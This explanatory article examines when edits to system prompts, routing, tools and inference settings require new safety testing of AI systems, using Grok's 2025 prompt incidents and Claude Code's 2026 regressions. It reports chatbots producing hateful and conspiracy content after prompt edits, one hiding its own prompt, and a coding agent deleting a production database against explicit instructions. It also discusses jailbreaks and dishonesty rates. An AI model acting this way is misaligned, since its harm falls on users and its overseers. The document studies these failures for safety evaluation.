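# When changes to system prompts, routing, tools or inference settings call for a new safety assessment

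## What a deployed AI system contains besides its weights

A deployed AI system is a trained model plus the instructions, software and permissions through which people use it. The model consists of its weights, the numbers set by training. The configuration is everything else that shapes the system's behaviour: hidden instructions at the start of each conversation, a component that picks a model for each request, tools such as a browser, filters on inputs and outputs, and a setting for how much computation goes into an answer. Developers commonly test a model for safety before release and publish the results in a report called a system card. They then keep editing the configuration, sometimes within days, while the weights stay the same. These edits can change how the system behaves or let it take new actions, so the published results may no longer describe the system people are using.

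### One request, step by step

When a user sends a message to a chat assistant, the assistant's software puts a system prompt in front of the message before the model receives it. The user usually never sees this text. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes the system prompt as a set of guidelines that lasts for the whole conversation and takes precedence over what the user types. In the paper's example, a system prompt that forbids copyrighted content overrides a request for a picture of Mario and Luigi. The model's developer writes the core rules, a company that builds a product on the model (the operator) can add its own, and any persona or style that the user picks ranks below both.

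Developers train their models to respect this ranking, which makes obedience likely but not guaranteed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company's fast model, gpt-5-main, had become worse on tests of whether it respects the ranking. The prompt is the easiest part of the system to change, because an edit takes effect at once and needs no retraining. Neumann and colleagues count several edits to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok within one week of July 2025.

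Next, a router selects the model that will answer. According to OpenAI, GPT-5's router at launch chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller "mini" models took over. Only the developer can change this kind of router, but the changes can be continuous. OpenAI kept training its router on signals such as users' switching between models. The flight request could reach one set of weights in March and another in April, even though nobody had retrained either model.

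The selected model then generates intermediate reasoning before it acts. The reasoning effort setting controls how much it generates. Raising this setting is one of several ways to increase inference compute, the computation used to produce an answer rather than to train the model. A programmer can often change the setting from one request to the next. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, the model of that name came with an effort parameter that defaults to high and can also be set to medium or low. The highest setting does not always give the best results. In a correction to the system card for a later model, Fable 5, Anthropic noted that the model had done best on one benchmark at "high" effort, not at "max" as it had originally reported.

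The model needs a browser to look up flights and access to the user's mailbox to email a colleague, but the model itself only produces text. A program around it, called the scaffold or harness, finds the tool calls in that text, carries them out, adds the results to the model's input and runs the model again, until it produces a final answer. Tool access can come from the developer who adds a browser to the product, from an operator, or from a user who connects a mailbox, and it takes effect as soon as someone switches it on. The scaffold is ordinary software and changes as fast as other software does. It also contains rules that matter for safety. For example, after GPT-5 has called a connector (a link to an outside account such as email), OpenAI lets its browser see only stored copies of web pages, so that no live request can carry private data out. Deleting that rule would reopen a route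 for data theft without changing the weights or the list of tools.

The last component is the safeguard classifiers, separate models that screen inputs or outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights but different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to the general public with additional safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 goes to vetted customers with some of those safeguards relaxed. When a classifier fires, it can end the conversation or hand it to a less capable model. The developer can tighten or loosen classifiers at any time, and for some users only. A safeguard can also be trained into the weights and turned on by configuration. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra explains that the company trained the model to be able to refuse more broadly when a user has been flagged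 as high risk.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts these components into layers. The model layer holds the weights, including versions that a host has compressed to lower numerical precision. The system layer holds prompts, classifiers, tool access, routing, computation budgets and retrieval (looking up stored documents to add to a request). The surface layer covers differences between the places where people use the same model, such as a chatbot and an API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests). For example, Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have. The paper calls a change in any layer a silent update if it materially affects users and the provider does not publicly tie it to a named version and date. Of the seven sampled providers with both a chatbot and an API, none disclosed which dated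 version of a model its chatbot was running.

### What a safety assessment measures and what it infers

A pre-release assessment runs particular weights in particular configurations on a finite set of test inputs and grades the outputs. The developer then infers from the results how the released system will behave. That inference also applies to a particular time. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes a statement in which OpenAI describes system cards as covering "safety metrics at launch".

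A little notation shows where the inference can fail. Let W stand for the weights, C for the configuration and x for the input, which includes the user's request and any web pages or files that arrive during the work. The system's output is then

y = f(W, C, x).

Models choose their words partly at random, so f strictly gives a probability for each possible output. A safety score S(W, C) is the share of test inputs for which the output passes. Testing in configuration C₀ yields an estimate of S(W, C₀), whereas users care about S(W, C₁), where C₁ is the configuration in front of them. Holding W fixed does not make the two equal. Someone has to show, or at least argue, that the difference between C₀ and C₁ hardly matters for the score in question. (The test inputs may also differ from what real users send. That is a separate problem, and it exists even when nobody changes anything.)

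A system prompt can greatly change a model's safety results. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with plainly harmful requests, 94.67% of responses were harmless through the API with no system prompt, compared with 99.53% on the claude.ai website with a near-final version of the product's prompt. The failure rate was therefore about eleven times as high without the prompt. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 60% of the time (±14 points) through the API without a prompt and 94% of the time (±7 points) on the website. Anthropic credits the safety instructions in the prompt. It ran both tests without its production classifiers and used deliberately strict graders, so the figures overstate the danger to an ordinary customer, though not the effect of the prompt. These differences are larger than many between one model and its successor, although OpenAI's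 remark in the GPT-5 card that system prompts have "a more limited impact" than further training may hold in general.

The effect of a system prompt varies by model, so a tester cannot measure it once and apply the same correction to every model. Moving from the bare API to the website raised Fable 5.1's score by 4.86 points but Claude Opus 5's by only 2.20. Opus 5 was safer than Fable 5.1 without a system prompt but less safe with one.

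The evidence on scaffolds is more mixed. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, and graded 60,112 responses. Two scaffolds changed the average score by less than a point. The third, a "map-reduce" design that splits a question into pieces for separate model calls and merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. On the same test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse with map-reduce and Meta's Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. Much of this probably comes from how the models were tested. The scaffold dropped the answer options from the multiple-choice questions it split, and Gringras found that changing only a question's format can shift scores by roughly 5 to 20 points. The study is therefore good evidence that a score from one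 configuration may not carry over to another, but weaker evidence that map-reduce makes a model more dangerous.

Testing the whole system can also reveal effects that no test of its parts would. Anthropic ran its automated behavioural audit on Fable 5.1 with the classifiers on and with fallback to older models. Behaviour became slightly worse on several measures because a less well-behaved model continued the conversation after a classifier fired. That model was also less able to give dangerous help, so the net effect on risk is unclear from the scores.

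### Capability, propensity and affordance

A configuration change can alter three different things about a system, and they call for different tests.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task when it "tried". Configuration can add a capability. For example, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues describe a model with no skill in cyberattacks whose system prompt contains the manual for an attack program, which the model can learn from on the spot.

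A propensity is what a system tends to do among the things it can do. The safety instructions on claude.ai changed a propensity of Fable 5.1, since its knowledge was the same with or without them.

An affordance is something the model can do because of the tools and permissions in its setting. Internet access is the standard example. Sharkey and colleagues observe that GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers by itself but succeed once it can browse to an online calculator. In their terms, gaining an affordance expands what the model can do in practice without changing its "absolute" capabilities.

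Confusing capabilities, propensities and affordances leads to the wrong test. More capability means more success, so a tester can look for the highest score a system reaches. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that a propensity often has an ideal range, and that a system can fail by being above or below it. For example, the claude.ai prompt that cut Fable 5.1's harmful answers also raised its refusals of innocent requests from none to 0.34%. Affordances determine how much harm a bad propensity can do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. With read-only access, it could have disobeyed those instructions without destroying any data.

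### The possible responses to a change

A developer that has changed a configuration can respond in ways that range from logging the change to repeating the assessment. An internal log entry records what changed, when and on whose authority. It doesn't prevent faults, but without it nobody can trace a later fault to its cause. The developer can also disclose the change publicly. When Anthropic altered a Fable 5 safeguard that it had already described in the system card, it noted in the revised card's changelog that the safeguard now hands the conversation to an Opus model.

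A regression test reruns a short, fixed set of earlier checks to see whether old faults have returned. OpenAI uses such tests to confirm that Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of its refusals) from previous rounds of testing. Regression tests are short enough to run on every edit, but they miss faults that nobody has seen before. A more thorough option is to repeat selected evaluations. The developer works out what the change could plausibly affect and measures that afresh, for instance by planting hostile instructions in web pages once a system has gained a browser. Anthropic's audit of Fable 5.1 with classifiers on took place before release, but it gives an idea of the scale, with about 720 test investigations per model compared with about 4,100 in the main audit. A full reassessment re-examines the risks themselves and ends in a new judgement on whether to deploy.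 For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, this covered seven areas of evaluation and involved outside testers as well as Anthropic's own staff.

Requiring a full reassessment after every edit would prevent a developer from repairing a faulty prompt on the day it found the fault, while requiring one only for new weights would let a developer give a chat model an email account without testing anything. Existing governance frameworks, including the EU's, refer to "material" or "substantial" changes, but Abraham and Bucknall object that these words rarely come with a clear behavioural threshold.

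### Assess the weights or assess the system

One school of thought starts from the weights, because training puts the capabilities there. On this view, testers should measure the most the weights can do, with safeguards off and good tools available, and treat the result as a ceiling for every product that uses them. If the ceiling is low enough, later edits to prompts and filters need no new capability test. Anthropic follows this logic in part when it tests Mythos 5.1 without safeguards to see the model's underlying capabilities. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends a modest version of the view, in which some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its context.

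Capability tests can only establish a ceiling for the tools and scaffolds the testers had. OpenAI says Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws "with the right tools and access", and better tools may become available after the test. Tests can't establish a similar ceiling for propensities, because a new prompt can strengthen or weaken them.

The opposing school starts with the system users interact with, which always includes more than the weights. Traditional safety engineering has always worked this way. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, while work on large language models typically looks at dangers apart from any specific use. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most safety questions cannot be answered without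 a specified context. For example, a phishing email is an ordinary email with a link to a malicious site, and the model that writes it has no information about where the link leads. They make exceptions for outputs that are harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, and they make a weaker claim about risks other than deliberate misuse. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that any proposal to widen a system's affordances should undergo an audit.

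This position is hard to apply fully because ten on-off settings already give 1,024 configurations, before counting the different prompts that operators write. Nobody will test them all, so even a developer that assesses systems must treat results from some configurations as evidence about others. OpenAI did this with gpt-5-thinking-pro, which is the gpt-5-thinking model with extra computation running in parallel. It judged its safety results for gpt-5-thinking to be "strong proxies" and did not rerun those evaluations in the more powerful setting. That is reasonable for refusals but would be riskier for dangerous skills, since the extra computation is meant to let the model solve problems it would otherwise get wrong.

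## The Grok system-prompt incidents of 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is available on a website, in an app and on the social network X, where it replies publicly to posts that tag "@grok". Three times in 2025, xAI blamed a run of biased or hateful answers on text that had entered the model's instructions. On this account, the configuration changed each time while the model's weights stayed the same.

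### February: a line about sources

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025. Within days the new model was naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading spreaders of misinformation. Then, on 23 February, users found a new instruction in its system prompt: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." According to MacRumors' *Grok AI Caught Hiding 'Misinformation' References to Musk and Trump* (2025), they found it by asking who spreads the most misinformation on X with the "Think" setting on. That setting displays the model's reasoning, and the reasoning repeated the instruction.

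Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the edit. He blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that Musk was not involved. *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (The Decoder, 2025) gives a slightly different account, in which a review before a larger update missed the line. xAI removed the line after users complained. The episode took place within a weekend, though none of these accounts gives the hour it began.

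Babuschkin promised no new controls. He argued that the system was working as it should, because xAI left its prompts open and users had caught the problem. But the prompt also contained an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin described as a way to stop the text from appearing in answers by accident.

A colleague who read the edit would have seen the problem without running the model. Asking Grok the misinformation question before and after the edit would have confirmed it. But xAI was used to changing the prompt in a hurry. Days earlier, Grok 3 had named Trump when asked who deserved the death penalty, and the company had added a line forbidding comment on such cases as a temporary fix.

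Monitoring the system prompt doesn't reveal every change, either. In April, The Decoder found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 again avoided naming Musk or Trump, although xAI maintained that the prompt was unchanged. The outlet suspected further training or some other intervention, but nobody outside the company could confirm this.

### May: one topic in every conversation

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the prompt of the Grok bot on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the edit directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic". The topic was "white genocide", a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers in South Africa. People who asked about a baseball player's salary, the renaming of HBO's streaming service or a picture of a dog received replies about South Africa. When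 users objected, Grok apologised and then often returned to the subject.

The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, first documented the pattern. CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it independently. The pattern lasted a few hours. X then appears to have deleted the replies, so later researchers must rely mostly on screenshots.

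xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" and restored the earlier prompt. It did not disclose who had made the change or how, as *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes. Nor did its statement include the altered text. The version that The Decoder reproduces came from Grok itself, and a model's description of its own prompt is weak evidence. Grok told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the theory, while it told other users that it had instructions to treat the theory as real.

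The prompt change may also have affected Grok's replies on topics other than South Africa. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, a figure it attributed to "mainstream" sources. The Decoder suggests that a general instruction to distrust mainstream narratives could explain both this reply and the South Africa replies, but xAI did not say whether the two were connected. If they were, a test limited to South African politics would have missed the Holocaust reply, which was the worse of the two effects.

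This time xAI promised remedies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented." Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists the remedies: xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

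The fault showed up in replies to ordinary questions, so a test with a few dozen questions on any subject would probably have exposed it before release. But a test only helps if the person making the change cannot skip it, and according to xAI, this person had skipped the review.

### July: sixteen hours of antisemitic posts

On 8 July Grok began praising Hitler and endorsing violence against Jews on X. It repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour, according to a letter from members of Congress that Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025) published.

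xAI explained the episode a few days later in a long statement, parts of which appear in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company had updated some code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before a request reaches the model. The update brought back a set of deprecated instructions, which are instructions that developers have retired but left in the software, and added them to what the model received. Staff noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July. At 3:13 p.m. they switched the bot off on X, a little over 16 hours after the update. The statement mentioned no rogue employee. It described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model".

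Most of the eleven restored instructions were innocuous, such as those to reply in the language of the post, leave out links and admit to guesses. xAI ran ablations to find the harmful ones, removing parts of the instructions to see which removals stopped the behaviour. Anthropic's line-by-line prompt tests, from 2026, use the same method. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines xAI singled out. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The last was to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

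xAI concluded that these lines led the bot to set aside its core values for the sake of an engaging answer. They also led it to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. The second effect explains why the fault would have been hard to catch with ordinary questions. In the notation f(W, C, x), the thread is part of the input x, and a line about matching the tone makes the output depend more heavily on x. In a thread about baseball the added text might change little. In a thread full of slurs, the same text asks for more slurs. A suitable test would therefore have had to include hostile threads.

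Another check would have taken less work. Software can store the complete text that the model receives and compare it before and after each release. That comparison would have revealed the eleven extra instructions, whatever part of the code had added them.

### What the published prompts could settle

By July xAI was publishing Grok's consumer prompts, as it had promised. Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that xAI had added instructions to them for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as it could substantiate them. xAI made this edit deliberately and publicly. It was separate from the restored instructions, and xAI did not list it among the causes in its statement.

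GitHub keeps a dated record of edits, from which Neumann and colleagues reconstruct what came next. xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line on 9 July, the day after it switched the bot off. It added a variant on 12 July, which allowed "politically incorrect" responses on the same condition. On 15 July it removed a passage that encouraged dry humour and accepted vulgarity, and it added one telling Grok to reach its own conclusions instead of relying on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. (Neumann and colleagues also apply the phrase "unauthorized changes" to July, but that was xAI's explanation for May.)

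Outsiders could therefore check the wording of the public line, the dates of the later edits and the posts themselves, but not whether the deprecated instructions had reached the model, because those came from unpublished code. They also could not check the ablations, because xAI did not report the number of runs, the rate of hateful replies with and without each line, or whether the public line was present during the tests. The last omission matters because the public line and one of the three blamed lines encourage similar behavior. The public line may have been harmless alone but made the effect of the restored lines worse. Removing the restored lines would stop the posts in that case too, so a successful repair does not rule it out.

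xAI may have deleted the public line on 9 July out of ordinary caution during a scandal, or because it had doubts about the line. The return of similar wording three days later fits the first explanation better.

xAI's promises in May covered unauthorised edits to the prompt, but the July fault came through a code update that changed the assembled instructions without anyone editing the public prompt file. xAI's disclosure has had other gaps. Willison records that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of the next model, did not reveal its system prompt when asked, although Babuschkin had once written that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected. xAI later released the code for Grok Build, a programming tool, including its prompts, but did so in a single upload that, as Willison points out, doesn't show how the code developed.

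### How much testing each kind of change received

xAI's July statement also describes its normal testing. When the company wants to connect a new version of the underlying model to the bot, it first evaluates the model by itself, for intelligence and what it calls "general hygiene". It then connects the model to the bot and tests the whole arrangement end to end. This includes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, and trials of the bot's special prompt and tools against the range of personas found on X.

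For other changes to the bot, xAI says only that it follows "standard procedures" to evaluate performance and behaviour before release. It does not say whether the upstream update went through those procedures. The update may have passed tests that contained no hostile threads, or it may have gone untested because nobody regarded it as a change to the bot. Better tests would address the first problem, and a wider definition of what needs testing would address the second.

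After the incident, xAI deleted the restored instructions and simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the hateful replies. It also added pre-release processes and better ways to observe the system, but described neither in detail. The simulation was close to the test that could have caught the fault on 7 July, although such a test is much easier to design once the bad threads exist.

On 21 July a bipartisan group of fourteen US senators and two representatives wrote to Musk about the same gap and requested answers by 11 August. They asked what safety testing xAI completes before it deploys an update to Grok, and whether any of it measures the risk of antisemitism or of promoting violence against Jews. They asked whether the company had followed a different process for the updates of 14 May and 4 July. They also asked whether evaluations before either update had shown signs of antisemitism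 and, if so, why xAI had released that update anyway.

The dates in the letter don't quite match xAI's account. The members treated the significant improvement to Grok that Musk announced on 4 July as the relevant update, but xAI blamed a code change made late on 7 July. A company could truthfully describe how it evaluated the 4 July update without mentioning the code change. The questions about May have a similar weakness, because testing before deployment reveals little about an edit that bypassed the process. A request for the date and test results of every change to the text reaching the model would have been harder to evade.

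### Whether the model was at fault

xAI's phrase "independent of the underlying language model" can mean two things. It can mean that the company changed something other than the model on 7 July. That is plausible, and xAI supports it by stating that no other service running on a Grok model was affected. The phrase can also suggest that the model's own properties played no part in the result. The ablations cannot establish this, because they varied the instructions. To test it, somebody would have to keep the instructions and the threads fixed and change the weights.

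xAI's statement reports no such comparison, but a later document compares how three Grok models respond to harmful system prompts. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), an automated auditing tool builds scenarios that invite a model to cooperate with misuse, and in some of them the system prompt itself encourages the misuse. The card gives the share of scenarios in which each model went along:

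| Model | Chat | Agentic tasks | With a system prompt that encourages misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 19% | 16% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 33% | 24% | 20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 14% | 18% | 32% |

Grok 4.20 does best of the three in ordinary chat but by far the worst when the system prompt is bad. xAI attributes this to the new model following system prompts more closely, including harmful ones. These scenarios are artificial, and a prompt that openly encourages misuse differs from a careless line about tone. Still, a company that moved from Grok 4 to Grok 4.20 and reran only the chat test would conclude that its product had become safer, even though a bad line in the system prompt had become about twice as dangerous.

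One of the restored instructions told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and Fortune dates a very similar instruction to a prompt update about two months earlier. If Grok ran with much of this text in May or June without a comparable wave of hateful posts, something else must have been different in July. It could have been other parts of the prompt, the threads users started, or the weights, if the improvement Musk announced on 4 July included new ones. xAI could find out by running the old text on the old model.

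It is fair to say that the code update triggered the July posts, but it is unknown whether a different model would have produced them under the same instructions. A developer needs to know this before reusing a prompt with a new model.

### Safeguards that are themselves prompts

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported at the time. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), in a version dated 20 August, shows how much the company relied on prompts for safety. Its main protection against deception, political bias and similar tendencies was to put instructions against them in the system prompt. For harmful requests it also used training and input filters.

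According to xAI, putting the refusal policy in the prompt led Grok 4 to refuse "far more" harmful requests, and a warning about jailbreaks made them much less successful. xAI also says that instructions to be honest lowered the rate of lying and that the prompt reduced political bias and sycophancy. The card does not give results with and without the instructions for any of these claims. Its tables give one result per test, apparently with the safety instructions in place, so a reader cannot work out what the rates would be without them. In these tables, Grok 4 answered 0% of plainly harmful requests and gave dishonest answers to 43% of the questions in MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that pressure a model to contradict beliefs it states elsewhere. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) later reported that the refusal results in earlier cards covered only the English prompts because of an error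 in the settings.

xAI's card also lacks any separate results for the bot on X, where all the July incidents occurred. Its figures for deception, bias and sycophancy cover only the API.

CyberScoop reported that the security company SplxAI ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios on Grok 4 and found it very easy to jailbreak when it had no system prompt. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives results with and without an added prompt passage for a cheaper model, which can answer with or without reasoning first. The passage included the sentence "Answer factual questions truthfully and do not mislead the user." It cut dishonest answers on MASK by more than half with reasoning on, from 47% to 21%, but by only about a seventh with reasoning off, from 63% to 54%. A developer that measured the effect with reasoning on would therefore greatly overestimate the protection with reasoning off. xAI's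 standard prompt for Grok 4 Fast did not include the passage, but the company recommended instructions of this kind, with reasoning on, to developers whose products depend on truthfulness.

When a safeguard is written into a system prompt, any edit to the prompt may change the safeguard, even if it deletes nothing. A new line can counteract an old one, as xAI believes the restored instructions did in July. Even a stylistic edit therefore warrants at least a rerun of the safety tests that the prompt helped the model pass.

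One way to limit the danger is to separate the safety text from the rest of the prompt. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes a fixed safety passage that the company inserts at the start of the prompt in every evaluation and deployment. Customers' instructions come after it, and xAI trains the model to give the safety passage precedence. The passage is therefore the same in testing and in use, but the rest of the configuration can still vary, and the model may not always give the passage precedence.

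Another option is to train the safeguard into the model's weights. xAI trained Grok 4.1 to be honest and less sycophantic, and reports that the training helped. Yet Grok 4.1 answered 46–49% of the MASK questions dishonestly, slightly more than Grok 4 with its prompt, and its sycophancy rate was 19–23%, compared with 7% for the prompted Grok 4. Other differences between the models may account for part of this, but on these tests training did not do better than the prompt it was meant to improve on. Dishonesty fell to 27% in Grok 4.20, and xAI suspects this is partly because the model follows instructions better. xAI also blames better instruction-following for the model's greater vulnerability to harmful system prompts, so making prompts more effective as safeguards may also make faulty prompts more dangerous.

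Prompts can also interfere with testing. Grok 4.20 has a mode in which several copies of the model work together, each with its own instructions. The MASK honesty test has to replace the system prompt, which would disrupt those instructions, so xAI published no honesty result for that mode.

xAI's release rule depends on a score that prompts and settings can change. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the rule, which requires a dishonesty rate below 50% on the MASK benchmark, and points out that Grok Code Fast 1 had a rate of 71.9% when xAI released it. Under the same rule, Grok 4 Fast would pass with reasoning on and fail with it off, although both modes use the same model.

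### A change on the website that the API did not show

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) suggests that such changes can go unnoticed when they don't produce anything as conspicuous as the July posts. The researchers asked several chatbots to rate the scientific reliability of a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science from 0 to 100. The passage moves from accepted ideas about evolution and kinship to the claim that migration erodes a population's genetic continuity. The researchers queried each model through its API, with 20 to 30 runs per condition, and by hand on its free website.

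Between 27 October and 3 November 2025, Grok 4 on the website gave the claim scores from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33.2 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 30.6. Between 8 and 11 November, the mean was 71.0 and the standard deviation 2.0. Through the API, the mean was 24.8 in both periods. The website's answers had changed from erratic to consistently approving, and xAI had announced no new version. Grok still correctly rated two control statements, one stating basic evolutionary theory and one a discredited theory of inheritance, so its general knowledge of biology seems not to have changed.

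Scarso and colleagues do not state how many website runs these two rounds included, and they describe both rounds as exploratory, so the first mean is unreliable. The drop in spread is harder to dismiss, because even with five runs in each round, chance would very rarely produce a fall from 30.6 to 2.0. However, the result concerns only one passage and one form of question.

The evidence that a prompt edit caused the shift is much weaker. On 7 November Musk reposted a message that cited unnamed sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts. The timing is consistent with a prompt edit, but xAI published nothing to confirm it, and Scarso and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how or why the website changed. Their data would fit at least as well if xAI had started to send free users to Grok 4 Fast under the old label. When they tested that model through the API later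 that month, it scored exactly 70 in all 20 runs, close to the new website score, so switching models would have produced much the same jump without a prompt edit. A mixture of models behind the website could also explain the wide scatter in the first round.

A regression test that used only the API would have missed the November shift, whichever explanation is right. By February 2026 the gap between the API and the website had reversed. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 75.0 through the API, while on the website it answered 0 in thirteen of fifteen runs and 40 and 42 in the other two. Scarso and colleagues interpret the bare zeros as a malfunction rather than a considered rejection of the claim. Finding the cause of the November shift would require xAI's internal record of prompt and routing changes between 3 and 8 November.

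## The Claude Code regressions of March and April 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is a scaffold in which a Claude model reads and edits files and runs commands. Anthropic has published much of the kind of record about it that xAI kept private. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April 2026, traced weeks of complaints to three changes in the scaffold and its settings. The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API. The model weights stayed the same.

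Anthropic measured harm to code quality but reported no safety tests of the three changes, so nobody outside the company knows whether safety results changed as well. The postmortem still matters for safety testing because Anthropic explains which checks the changes passed and why those checks missed the faults.

### A lower default for reasoning effort

When Anthropic brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, it set the default reasoning effort to high. The model sometimes thought for so long that the interface looked frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Claude Code sends this setting to the model with each request, so Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 thought less before acting unless the user chose a different setting.

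In this case, internal evaluations had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the trade worthwhile. Users disagreed, but most stayed at medium even after Anthropic added notices and a selector to remind them that they could raise the setting. An assessment run only at high effort would therefore have tested a setting that most of the affected users were no longer using.

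Anthropic dates the reversal to 7 April, but its release notes show that it happened in stages. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.94*, a copy of that day's notes, records that the default went back to high for Team and Enterprise customers and for people paying through the API or a cloud platform. According to a weekly digest from Anthropic, Pro and Max subscribers using the two 4.6 models got the higher default only in late April, about two weeks later than the postmortem suggests.

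Anthropic had disclosed the original change, at least in part. It told Max and Team subscribers in its release notes that Opus 4.6 now defaulted to medium effort (NewReleases, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*), and Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that a pop-up had also announced the change. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported that many users still complained that the company had not drawn attention to it. The change was not a silent update by Abraham and Bucknall's definition, because Anthropic tied it to a version and a date.

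### A bug that discarded earlier reasoning

Claude Code normally resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn, including the model's earlier reasoning, so that the reasons for past edits remain available to it. To save money and time, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of the conversation in a cache. They delete the copy after a period of inactivity and must process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports Cherny's extreme example of a user who returns after an hour to a conversation of 900,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and uses a significant part of a usage limit with one message.

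On 26 March Anthropic tried to reduce that cost. When a user resumed a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to drop the old reasoning once and then go back to sending the full history. Because of a bug, it dropped the reasoning at every later turn too and preserved only the latest block. A message sent while the model was using a tool also counted as a new turn, so the model could lose its reasoning about its current task. It kept working without a record of its reasons, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The altered requests also missed the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

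The bug affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 until 10 April. It had got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of code), end-to-end tests (which run the whole program), automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. Most of these checks were unlikely to catch it because it appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder to reproduce. One affected message queuing on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

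Anthropic calls resumed sessions a corner case. Willison (2026) estimates that he spends more time in such sessions than in new ones, and he had eleven open when he wrote *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a note that shares the postmortem's title. He is one heavy user, and Anthropic did not publish the share of sessions that sit idle for an hour. But a company can check that share before deciding what to test.

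An engineer could have found this fault without a large evaluation by setting the program's clock forward an hour, resuming a session, sending three messages and counting the blocks of reasoning in each request. Anthropic instead emphasised better code review. It ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code again, and Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because Anthropic already knew the code contained a bug and did not say how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

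### A word limit in the system prompt

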